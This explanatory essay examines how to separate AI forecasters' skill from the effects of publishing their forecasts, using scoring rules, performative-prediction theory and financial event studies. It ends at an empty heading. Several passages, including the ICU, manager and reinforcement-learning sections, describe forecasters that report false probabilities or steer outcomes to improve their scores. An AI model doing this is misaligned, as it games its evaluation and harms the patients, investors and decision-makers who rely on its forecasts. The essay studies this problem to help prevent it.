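# Separating forecasting skill from announcement effects when scoring influential AI forecasters

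## AI forecasters that people act on

An AI forecaster is a program, usually a large language model with search tools and a research routine built around it, that estimates how likely future events are. People have begun to act on these estimates, and in some settings their actions change the outcome being forecast. A long run of correct forecasts may therefore reflect the system's skill, its large following, or both. The same problem arose long ago in finance with newspaper share tips and television stock pickers, and many of the methods for dealing with it come from there.

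In a hypothetical example, an AI system with a large following predicts on Monday morning that a small company's shares, then trading at $10, will rise. About $1 million of the shares change hands on a normal day, but that day the system's followers place another $3 million of buy orders. Shareholders demand higher prices, and the shares close at $10.80. The system's public record now shows a correct call and an 8% gain, although nothing about the company has changed and the price would have stayed near $10 without the prediction.

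In a second case, the system has worked out from shipping records that the company is about to report good sales. When the report comes out at noon, the price rises to $10.80 and the record shows the same 8% gain. The price would have risen just as much if nobody had read the pick.

The *announcement effect* is the difference between the outcome when the operator publishes a forecast and the outcome if the operator had withheld it. It is 80 cents in the first story and zero in the second. *Forecasting skill* here means accuracy about what would have happened without the forecast's influence, and only the second system showed any.

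Investors already trade on AI picks. *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026) describes a portfolio that the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira and his firm, AI Finance Labs, run with research and ideas from Anthropic's language model Claude. It started in March 2026 with $50,000. By 4 August it had gained 19.04%, against 12.24% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and investors had put about $27 million into copying its trades. A month later, the portfolio's gain had reached 31.1%, and the amount invested in copying it had reached $49.4 million. Growth in the holdings accounts for only about $3 million of that increase, so investors must have added roughly $20 million of new money.

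Whether the portfolio moved any prices depends on what it held. Trading $20 million would not noticeably move a share that trades billions of dollars a day, but it would move the small company's share price in the example. The published returns are not enough to determine whether prices moved. They are also not a clean test of Claude, because Lopez-Lira's team sets the strategy and the risk limits.

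### Scoring a forecast

A forecast gives a probability or a number for something that people can later check, while a recommendation tells someone what to do. "Buy this share" implies a forecast that the share will do better than the alternatives, but it usually doesn't specify by when, by how much or with what probability. Whoever scores the recommendation has to supply those details, which is why the Claude portfolio is shown alongside an index.

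The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that a share will close higher on Friday than on Monday. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the share falls instead, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

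The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true beliefs, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. A forecaster that believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting either 100% or 60% instead would raise the expected score to 0.20, which is worse.

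The condition that a forecast must not affect the outcome is easy to overlook, because it has held well enough for most of the history of forecasting contests.

### How good the systems are

On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human ones. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The program used subagents, cited 212 sources and estimated a 7% chance, taking five minutes and costing $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events) gave 5 to 10%. Nobody will know who was right until 2040, so contests with many questions and short deadlines provide more useful evidence.

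The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. In July 2026 the Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave scores on the benchmark's index, where perfect foresight earns 100 and always forecasting 50% earns 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster who gave several events a 68.9% chance each would score 68.9 if they all happened, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

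The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. They covered different questions, and the Institute adjusts for difficulty by statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that on questions drawn from prediction markets, an AI system may simply be repeating the market price. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in making this objection, but there is evidence to support it. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found none that demonstrably beat the price it was shown, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters did not demonstrably beat the market price either. A respectable score can therefore come from something other than the forecaster's own insight, even when the forecast has no influence on the outcome.

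The forecasting website Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison because its professionals and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. However, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

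It would be rash to let an AI system estimate its own announcement effect and subtract it. The system would have to answer "What would this share have done if I had said nothing?", which is a conditional question, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", and harder than most because it involves cause and effect. Alexander (2026) explained in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems about a year earlier did markedly worse on conditional questions, and that the experts Alexander spoke to still put them behind top superforecasters in November 2026.

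### From tournaments to followers

Tournaments have mostly been able to ignore the influence of forecasts on outcomes because hardly anyone acts on what the entrants forecast. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions on Metaculus, and no one changes their plans because of what one bot among that many forecasts. Organisers also take precautions, as when Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts while questions were open in the second quarter of 2025. Many questions are also about things a tournament entry could not affect, such as wars or the unemployment rate. ForecastBench, for example, generates many of its questions from economic statistics, records of armed conflict and Wikipedia data.

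It also generates some questions from Yahoo! Finance. A share-price forecast that stays in a benchmark file doesn't affect the price. If the same forecast is sent to 50,000 people before the market opens, it may move the price, which would break the Brier score's condition that forecasts don't influence outcomes.

Investors can already act on AI forecasts automatically through copy trading. *Copy Trading and the Rise of the Shadow Intermediary* (Guan, 2026) describes platforms on which investors link their accounts to a "leader" and automatically copy the leader's trades. Autopilot, the platform that offers the Claude portfolio, reported more than $450 million under management, much of it presumably following politicians and hedge fund managers. Sikder put the AI share, as of July 2026, at about $200 million from nearly 52,000 investors across seven portfolios. Such copying is close to a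 worst case for measuring influence, because the orders are all in the same direction and arrive close together.

The German bank Scalable Capital, which has over a million customers, now lets them place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but the customer must approve each trade first (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*).

Surveys partly show how far people follow AI advice when they have the choice. In July 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) questioned 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers. It also reports that 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone, even though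 73% knew that the output can be wrong. Trust is lower among the general public. Roughly 26% trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, according to JURIST's *UK financial regulator publishes landmark AI review*.

What people do in an experiment is better evidence of their trust in a tool than what they say about it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choices. 81% did, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, going about half the way. Because the portfolios were assigned at random, the researchers could compare the two groups' final choices directly. These differed by about 37% as much as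 the two recommendations did. Adding a short explanation to the advice made no detectable difference.

The money was hypothetical and the models date from 2024, so the 37% figure can't be assumed to hold for real money or newer models. It does suggest that an AI system can shift a lot of money even if nobody follows its advice completely. If a million people each move a third of the way toward that advice, their combined trades could still be large.

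Influence may also be hard to attribute to one system. Lopez-Lira, the professor behind the Claude portfolio, has studied trading strategies that language models generate, and *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading* quotes his description of "very strange, correlated trading behaviour". If several models favour the same shares, a price jump after one system's pick may be partly caused by another system's followers.

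### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A *performative forecast* is one whose publication changes the probability or size of the outcome it predicts. For example, when a video platform predicts that a viewer will watch a clip, it shows them the clip because of that prediction, which makes them more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought this effect made economic forecasting invalid. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied with formal work on whether a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and still be right by finding a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after people react to it.

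A forecast is *self-fulfilling* when publishing it pushes the outcome towards it. In the standard example, firms that read a forecast of inflation raise their own prices. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who reserved the term for beliefs that start out false and become true because people act on them. The looser definition above is more useful for scoring, because a stock pick can be partly right at first and become more right because people buy the stock.

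A *self-defeating* forecast, by contrast, makes the outcome it predicts less likely. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed take another road, and the jam never forms. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives an electoral example in which a candidate's supporters hear that victory is nearly certain and stay at home, so the result is closer than predicted. The forecaster's record suffers even though the forecast was right about what would have happened had it not been announced. An evaluation designed only to detect undeserved credit would miss this.

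The distortion can be large. Suppose that the share in the earlier example had a 50% chance of rising until followers of the 80% forecast bought it and lifted the chance to 80%. Unpublished, the forecast would have earned an average Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Published, it earns 0.16, so the system appears well informed only because followers acted on its forecast.

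The first tool finance offers for separating forecasting skill from announcement effects is the event study. Researchers collect many recommendations, note exactly when each became public, and align them so that publication falls on day zero. For each share, they take the return over a short period around that day and subtract the return they would have expected given how the market, or a set of similar shares, did over the same period. The difference is the *abnormal return*. Any single abnormal return is mostly noise, because companies have news of their own, but the noise tends to cancel when researchers average over hundreds of picks, so a jump at day zero stands out. For the Claude portfolio, the study would start from the moment Autopilot's users could see each trade and measure how much of the share's gain arrived just afterwards. If the price jumped then, followers may have pushed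 it up, or the trade may have given investors accurate information. Researchers therefore keep watching the price for days or weeks to see whether it falls back.

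## What an accuracy score measures when a forecast changes its outcome

An event study measures how far a price moved after a forecast came out. To judge the forecaster, we also need to know what score the same forecasts would have earned if nobody had read them.

In statistical terms, each forecast has two *potential outcomes*. Y(published) is what happens if the operator publishes the forecast, and Y(withheld) is what happens if the operator withholds it. The announcement effect is Y(published) − Y(withheld), which for the small company's share was $10.80 − $10.00 = $0.80. An evaluator can observe only one of the two outcomes for any forecast and has to estimate the other.

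A score splits in the same way. If S(f, Y) is the score that forecast f earns when the outcome is Y, then

S(f, Y(published)) = S(f, Y(withheld)) + [S(f, Y(published)) − S(f, Y(withheld))]

The first term on the right measures forecasting skill. The bracketed term is the announcement effect's contribution to the score, which can be positive or negative. The equation is trivially true because it adds and subtracts the same quantity, but a public track record contains only the left-hand side.

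In a hypothetical case, an event has a probability of 0.5 if no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast f moves the probability to 0.5 + 0.8 × (f − 0.5), because followers close 80% of the gap between 0.5 and the forecast. A forecaster who knows nothing about the event announces 0.9. The probability rises to 0.82, and the expected Brier score is 0.82 × 0.1² + 0.18 × 0.9² = 0.154. If the forecast had been sealed (recorded and time-stamped, but not shown to anyone who could act on it), the expected score would have been 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41. An honest forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether it is published or sealed. Lower Brier scores are better, so the ignorant forecaster looks much better than an honest one when forecasts are published, but much worse when they are sealed.

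If an event has true probability q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is the sum of the forecast's error, (q − f)², and the event's unpredictability, q(1 − q), which is greatest when q is 0.5. Publication cut the error from 0.16 to 0.0064 and the unpredictability from 0.25 to 0.1476. So 60% of the improvement came from the event's probability moving towards the forecast, and 40% came from the event becoming easier to predict. The drop in unpredictability causes most of the problems with scoring rules described below.

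*Performative Prediction* makes a similar split for machine-learning models. A model can lower its error by *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is, or by *steering*, which means pushing the world towards a state where its error is lower. Here "the world as it is" means the world under the model currently in use. If we start instead from a world with no published forecast, the split is the one in the equation above.

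### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

Y(published) depends on which number the operator publishes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines a performative task as one in which the chance of an outcome depends on both the facts of the case and the prediction given. To publish a correct forecast, a forecaster has to find a fixed point, a number that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

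In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked whether there is always a forecast that remains correct after it is published. They distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. They argued that a correct public prediction is possible in principle as long as the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the expected winner or to the underdog.

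The argument can be drawn on a square, with the forecast, from 0 to 1, along the bottom, the resulting outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The outcome cannot be below 0 or above 1, so the response curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true.

A fixed point can be far from what would have happened without the forecast. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an experiment with fictional companies, in which a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the published forecast. If a company would have earned $100 million without a forecast, it earns $130 million when the forecast is $100 million, and $175 million when the forecast is $175 million (70 + 105). The $175 million forecast matches the outcome exactly, but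 it is $75 million more than the company would have earned without a forecast.

Real responses to forecasts often jump, because people act when a number crosses a threshold. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a simplified epidemic example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of a surge in cases is above 50%. The surge always comes without distancing and never comes with it. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true chance 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%, so no forecast can be correct. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in a smooth and otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

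A forecaster can get around the jumps by randomising. In the epidemic, it could toss a coin each time to choose between announcing 50% and 51%. A surge would follow every 50% forecast and no 51% forecast. But if we group these two nearly equal forecasts together, a surge follows about half of them. Grouped this way, the forecasts are almost perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events given roughly the same probability happen about that often. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them.

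But calibration may be worth very little here. Perdomo also showed that a calibrated forecaster can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst accuracy score of any forecaster considered. In the case where followers close 80% of the gap, for example, announcing 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its expected score of 0.25 is the worst that any announcement could earn. Announcing 0 or 1 would earn 0.10.

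Some situations have several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would match the forecast. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both the 10% and the 90% forecast, so a forecaster that cares only about its score has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, even though the bank would probably survive only in that case.

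### Why the best-scoring forecast can be false

A forecaster that knows how its audience will react may get a better score by avoiding the fixed point. Suppose that publishing f gives an event a probability of q = 0.2 + 0.5f. The fixed point, where f = q, is 0.4. The expected Brier score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which simplifies to q − 2qf + f². Substituting for q cancels the squared terms and leaves 0.2 + 0.1f. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster gets its best expected score by announcing 0, even though it knows the event will then have a 20% chance of happening.

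The table compares three forecasts, on the further assumption that the event has a probability of 0.3 when nobody hears a forecast.

| Forecast | Probability once published | Expected Brier score, published | Expected Brier score, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best public score) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 (true if withheld) | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 (fixed point) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Announcing 0 makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict, and the resulting gain in score outweighs the penalty for being wrong. A reader of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post that preceded the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, suggested that this may also explain human overconfidence. If confidence makes people more likely to succeed, a somewhat inflated forecast of their own success can benefit them.

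In the theory of performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and three colleagues set out in 2020, a forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes that the first one produces. The forecast of 0.4 is stable because, once it is announced, it is the number that best describes the event. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes that it would itself produce, which is true of the forecast of 0.

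Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the conflict is normal. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only reporting one's actual belief gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence), there is a situation with a single fixed point in which some other report scores better. This happens even when the forecast's influence is dampened. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

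The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability depends on α, the change in the event's probability per unit change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives f − q = α(f − 0.5), where f is the forecast and q is the true probability once the forecast is announced. The best forecast is therefore further from 50% than the true probability is, by α times the forecast's distance from 50%. If α is 0.2 and the fixed point is 70%, the best forecast is about 77%, and the true probability is then about 71%. If the probability responds linearly to the forecast, this formula holds only for α below 0.5. At 0.5 or above, the forecaster generally scores best by announcing 0% or 100%.

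The general bounds in the paper imply that, for a yes-or-no event, the report with the best expected Brier score differs from the true probability by at most α/2. The fixed point differs from it by at most α/(2(1 − α)) when α is below 1. With α at 0.5, these limits are 25 and 50 percentage points, and the errors in the table are not far below them, at 20 and 40 points.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that an evaluator who knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to the truth as desired. But a rule that keeps the error very small must be very lopsided. To keep the error within one percentage point when α may be as high as 0.5, their formula penalizes a small mistake near a probability of two-thirds about 65 times as heavily as the same mistake near one-half. They also proved that any rule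 with such a tight limit on error is similarly lopsided, and that the lopsidedness grows exponentially as that limit tightens.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. Some error remains, and when the forecast has only weak influence, the error grows at least in proportion to that influence. This matters for share prices because a forecast of next month's price covers many possible outcomes. In simulations of 948 randomly generated situations with five outcomes each, the best-scoring reports were on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. The situations were artificial, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the errors would be for a real forecaster with followers.

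Rewarding accuracy can also lead a forecaster to make predictions that cause harm. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. A predictor that optimises its score will predict exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care, so nine in ten of these patients die. Its expected Brier score is 0.13, whereas any forecast that triggered the care would score 0.41 or worse.

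### Changing the question or the score

Boeken and colleagues proved a broader impossibility result. A forecast influences some intermediate choice, such as whether officials order distancing, and that choice influences the outcome. If the evaluator does not know how the choice depends on the forecast, an ordinary scoring rule cannot be proper across all the possibilities, unless it is a trivial one such as giving everyone the same score. The proof uses a situation where accurate forecasts lead to a choice whose results are hard to predict, while some inaccurate forecast leads to a choice whose results are easy to predict. They also propose two ways to avoid the problem.

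One is the *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate number for each way people might react. In the epidemic, the forecaster would say that the chance of a surge is 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both statements stay true whatever officials decide, so a correct forecast exists again. For a share pick, the forecaster would predict the price for each amount that followers might buy. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed reactions.

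Even then, the forecaster can gain by influencing which reaction occurs. Suppose a manager will pick whichever of two projects has the higher forecast, and their true chances of success are 50% and 25%. Honest forecasts lead the manager to pick the first project, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first project a 20% chance and the second its true 25%, the manager picks the second, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The false 20% is never scored because nobody tries the first project.

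Boeken and colleagues fix this by paying the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a proper score too small to make a worse decision worthwhile for the forecaster. The manager must then be able to value every result and know the smallest gap in value between any two choices. That may be realistic for a hospital choosing between operations, but it is harder to see how it would work for a million investors with different aims.

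Hudson found a fix that needs no such values. At least two forecasters answer the same conditional questions, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the manager to a project that is easier to predict, because it is easier for the others too. Suppose one forecaster gives the better project 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%. A manager who goes by the more favourable forecast still picks that project, and the first forecaster has a worse expected Brier score, 0.34 against 0.25. Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind remove the incentive to steer the manager.

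Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for eight actions. The training signal deliberately included the forecast's effect on the decision. Under the ordinary score, the models became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under joint scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, though joint scoring also did well in experiments where the two forecasts differed slightly.

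Competition alone does not help if the forecasts are unconditional and one forecaster has the larger audience. In the first invented case, the ignorant forecaster who announces 0.9 scores 0.154, while an honest rival who announces 0.5 scores 0.25 (lower is better). A leaderboard that ranks forecasters by public scores has the same problem whenever one entrant's followers can change the outcomes.

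The other solution Boeken and colleagues propose is to score only the error, (q − f)², and drop the unpredictability, q(1 − q), so that a forecaster gains nothing by making events easier to predict. In the table's example, announcing 0 now gets a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04, and announcing 0.4 gets none. Measures of how far a forecast is from the true probabilities, like this error term, are called *divergences*.

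Nobody observes q, so the evaluator has to estimate the divergence from repeated outcomes. If p̂ is the share of n outcomes in which the event happened, the estimate is (p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1). This works with as few as two outcomes. Suppose the forecast and the true chance are both 40%. The event happens both times with probability 0.16, giving an estimate of 0.36. It happens neither time with probability 0.36, giving 0.16, and once with probability 0.48, giving −0.24. The average estimate is zero, which is the true divergence for a correct forecast.

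The requirement for repeats is a serious limitation because an election or a particular company's third-quarter report happens only once. An evaluator could group similar questions that received the same forecast, but the estimate would then depend on how well the questions were grouped. A low divergence also doesn't demonstrate skill, because the evaluator calculates it from the outcomes after publication. The ignorant forecaster who announced 0.9 would have a divergence of 0.0064, compared with 0.16 if the forecast had been sealed.

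### Credit for foreseeing one's own effect

People disagree about whether a forecaster deserves credit for predicting the consequences of its own forecast. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) argues that people can judge a prophet's skill only if they ignored the prediction or didn't know about it, or if the event would have happened regardless. Levmore wants predictors to be tested in a black box, without announcing their predictions.

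Levmore's main example is the investor Warren Buffett, who buys a share at $30. The purchase pushes the price to $33, and others buy because Buffett did. Influence can also make Buffett look worse. Suppose Buffett avoids private equity (investment in companies whose shares do not trade publicly), and followers withdraw their money from it too. Private equity firms then have less to invest and pursue only their best targets, so their returns rise and Buffett's judgement looks mistaken. Levmore presents this as theory and doubts that anyone could confirm it with data.

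Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, starts from the needs of the person asking. Someone who asks for a forecast is going to read it, so a forecast made as if nobody will read it "describes the wrong world". In the example of the fictional company, a lender who hears "$100 million" and plans accordingly will be off by $30 million, even though the forecast would have been exactly right if it had not been announced.

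Heitzig would have the system report a range fixed by a mathematical rule, rather than let it choose among forecasts that would come true. If a founder asks about a startup's chance of success, and 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true once announced, choosing one of them amounts to deciding the founder's future. For simple yes-or-no questions, and provided the reactions behave regularly, the range runs from the probability with no information to the fixed point reached by asking repeatedly. In the table's example, that range would be 30% to 40%. The width of the range would show how much the announcement matters.

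The disagreement seems to be largely about what the accuracy score will be used for. A lender planning for conditions after a forecast is published needs a score that includes the announcement effect. An investor who wants to know whether an AI system understands companies should exclude the effect, because it comes from the system's followers. Prices would also rise after random picks if the system making them had the same followers.

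Foreseeing an announcement's effect is still a real ability, but it consists of knowledge about followers, which a forecaster with no followers can also have. In the first invented case, an outsider who worked out that the announcement of 0.9 would raise the probability to 0.82, and privately forecast 0.82, would expect a score of 0.148 and narrowly beat the forecaster who made the announcement. An evaluator who cares about both abilities can ask for two forecasts, one for each potential outcome, and score each forecast only when that outcome occurs.

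### What an AI system would learn from public scores

Developers already use these scores to train AI forecasters as well as to grade them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) surveys systems that use proper scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The main experiments in *AlphaBet* (2026) use the Brier score with its sign reversed as the reward, on questions that have already been settled. A forecast cannot change the answer to a settled question, so this kind of training does not directly reward influence.

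In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on live events. At 20:00 each day, their system asked the models up to 500 questions about the following day. At 20:30 the next evening, it looked up the answers and used the Brier scores to update the models. The models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days. The system stored the forecasts for training instead of publishing them, so they should not have influenced the outcomes. An operator with a large following could train models the same way on the forecasts it publishes.

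What the model learned would then depend on the training method, as Treutlein and Hudson explain. One kind of training treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. In the earlier example, where the event's probability is 0.2 + 0.5f, a forecast of 0 makes the event happen 20% of the time, so training moves the forecast to 0.2. The event then happens 30% of the time, then 35%, and the forecasts converge to the fixed point of 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges like this when outcomes respond weakly enough to the model, among other conditions.

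Reinforcement learning can lead to a different forecast. If the model tries out different public forecasts and training reinforces the ones with the best scores, it will drift towards 0, because a forecast of 0 averages a score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.24 for the honest forecast of 0.4. This can happen without the model planning to manipulate anyone or knowing that it has followers. The difference in scores is small compared with the luck in individual outcomes, so an evaluator would need about 830 resolved questions at each of the two forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard test at the 5% significance level. An operator that publishes 500 forecasts a day would have that many within four days.

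Details of the set-up could weaken the incentive. The reinforcement method in FutureWorld compares four attempts at the same question and scores them all against the same outcome. Making the event more predictable would tend to help all four, so no attempt would gain much advantage over the others. Joint scoring works for roughly the same reason. But if the operator published one of the four and followers moved the outcome towards it, that attempt would still score better than the other three.

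A safe training method may not be enough if someone selects among models afterwards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive *hidden* when a learner behaves as though it were absent, and warns that a change in the training set-up can make the learner start acting on it. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search over training settings that keeps whichever setting produces the best total score, which favours models that steer outcomes. An operator does something similar by keeping only the version with the best public record. Hudson adds that a model trained only on historical data might learn to search for high-scoring answers in general, and keep doing so on questions it can influence.

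This is still a prediction from theory and toy experiments. If it is right, a model trained on its public record would give more extreme forecasts where its followers have more power over the outcome. A model allowed to choose its own questions would also favour questions about small companies over questions about large ones. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) called for research on self-fulfilling AI forecasts, such as a recession forecast that frightens investors and so harms the economy.

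*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* describes one of two proposals that would remove the reward for influence. The system learns only from occasions when nobody was allowed to see its answer, which an operator could arrange by withholding some forecasts at random. It would therefore learn to predict Y(withheld), which has the drawback for the lender implied by Heitzig's argument.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would let a system predict the effects of its own forecasts but never reward it for those effects. The system would learn from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happened after a forecast was released would influence its training or the choice of its successor. They prove that such training is unlikely to produce dangerous systems, but only under a list of assumptions, and they state requirements for some essential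 parts without saying how to build them. A company that strictly followed the rule against feedback could not use a rival forecaster's better public record as a reason to replace its own, which is the most common use companies make of such records.

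## Measuring the price jump after publication

An event study uses a share's history to estimate what its return would have been if the pick had not been published. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) traces the method to James Dolley's 1933 study of 95 stock splits. The version researchers use today dates from the late 1960s.

### Estimating the return without the pick

The researcher starts by dating the event. For a newspaper column, day 0 is the day readers can first see it. Day −1 is the trading day before, and day 1 is the trading day after. The *event window* is the set of days over which the researcher looks for unusual price movements. It usually includes day 1, because a recommendation published after the market closes cannot affect the closing price until the next day.

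The researcher then works out how the share normally moves with the market, using an *estimation window* that ends before the event window begins. MacKinlay suggests 120 trading days in one example and uses 250 in another. If the estimation window included publication day, the jump would become part of what counts as normal. The usual formula is the *market model*:

R = a + bRm + e

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return on a broad market index. The slope b is how much the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, a is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, and e is the part of the share's return that a and b don't explain. The researcher chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared values of e over the estimation window.

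Suppose this gives a = 0.02% and b = 1.3. On publication day, the market rises 0.5% and the company's share price rises 4.0%. The model predicts a return of 0.02% + 1.3 × 0.5% = 0.67%, so the abnormal return is 4.0% − 0.67% = 3.33%. If nothing else affected the company that day, 3.33% is an estimate of the announcement effect on the day's return.

On its own, that estimate is mostly noise. If the unexplained part of this share's return has a standard deviation of 2% a day, an abnormal return at least this large, up or down, will occur on about one ordinary day in ten. Averaging over N independent picks reduces the standard error to the daily standard deviation divided by √N. For 100 picks, that is 0.2%, so an average abnormal return of 0.5% would be 2.5 standard errors from zero, above the usual 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

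To measure an effect that takes several days, the researcher adds up the daily averages to get the *cumulative abnormal return* (CAR). The noise accumulates too. If σ is the daily standard deviation and the window has L days, the test statistic is

t = CAR / (σ√(L/N))

With 100 picks and a five-day window, the standard error is 0.45%, and the CAR must be at least 0.88% to be significant.

Liang, Ramchander and Sharma (1995), in *The Performance of Stocks*, followed these steps for 120 professional picks from "Investment Dartboard", a *Wall Street Journal* column that compared such picks with randomly chosen shares. They fitted the market model on days −375 to −126, which left about six months on either side of publication for the event window. For the few sell recommendations, they counted a fall as a gain. The average abnormal return was 2.87% on publication day and 0.80% on the next. The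 standard error for a single day was about 0.24%, which gives a t of 11.8 for publication day. The two-day CAR was 3.66%, with a standard error of 0.24% × √2 = 0.34% and a t of 10.6.

MacKinlay's main example applies the same calculation to real company news, using 600 quarterly earnings announcements made between 1989 and 1993 by the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones index. When earnings beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, the average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was 0.97%. When earnings fell short by more than 2.5%, it was −0.68%, and when they were close to the forecast, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The professionals' tips moved prices about three times as much as good earnings did, although the Dow companies' prices are among the hardest to move. The size of a jump is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone has learned about the company.

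### Errors that create or hide a jump

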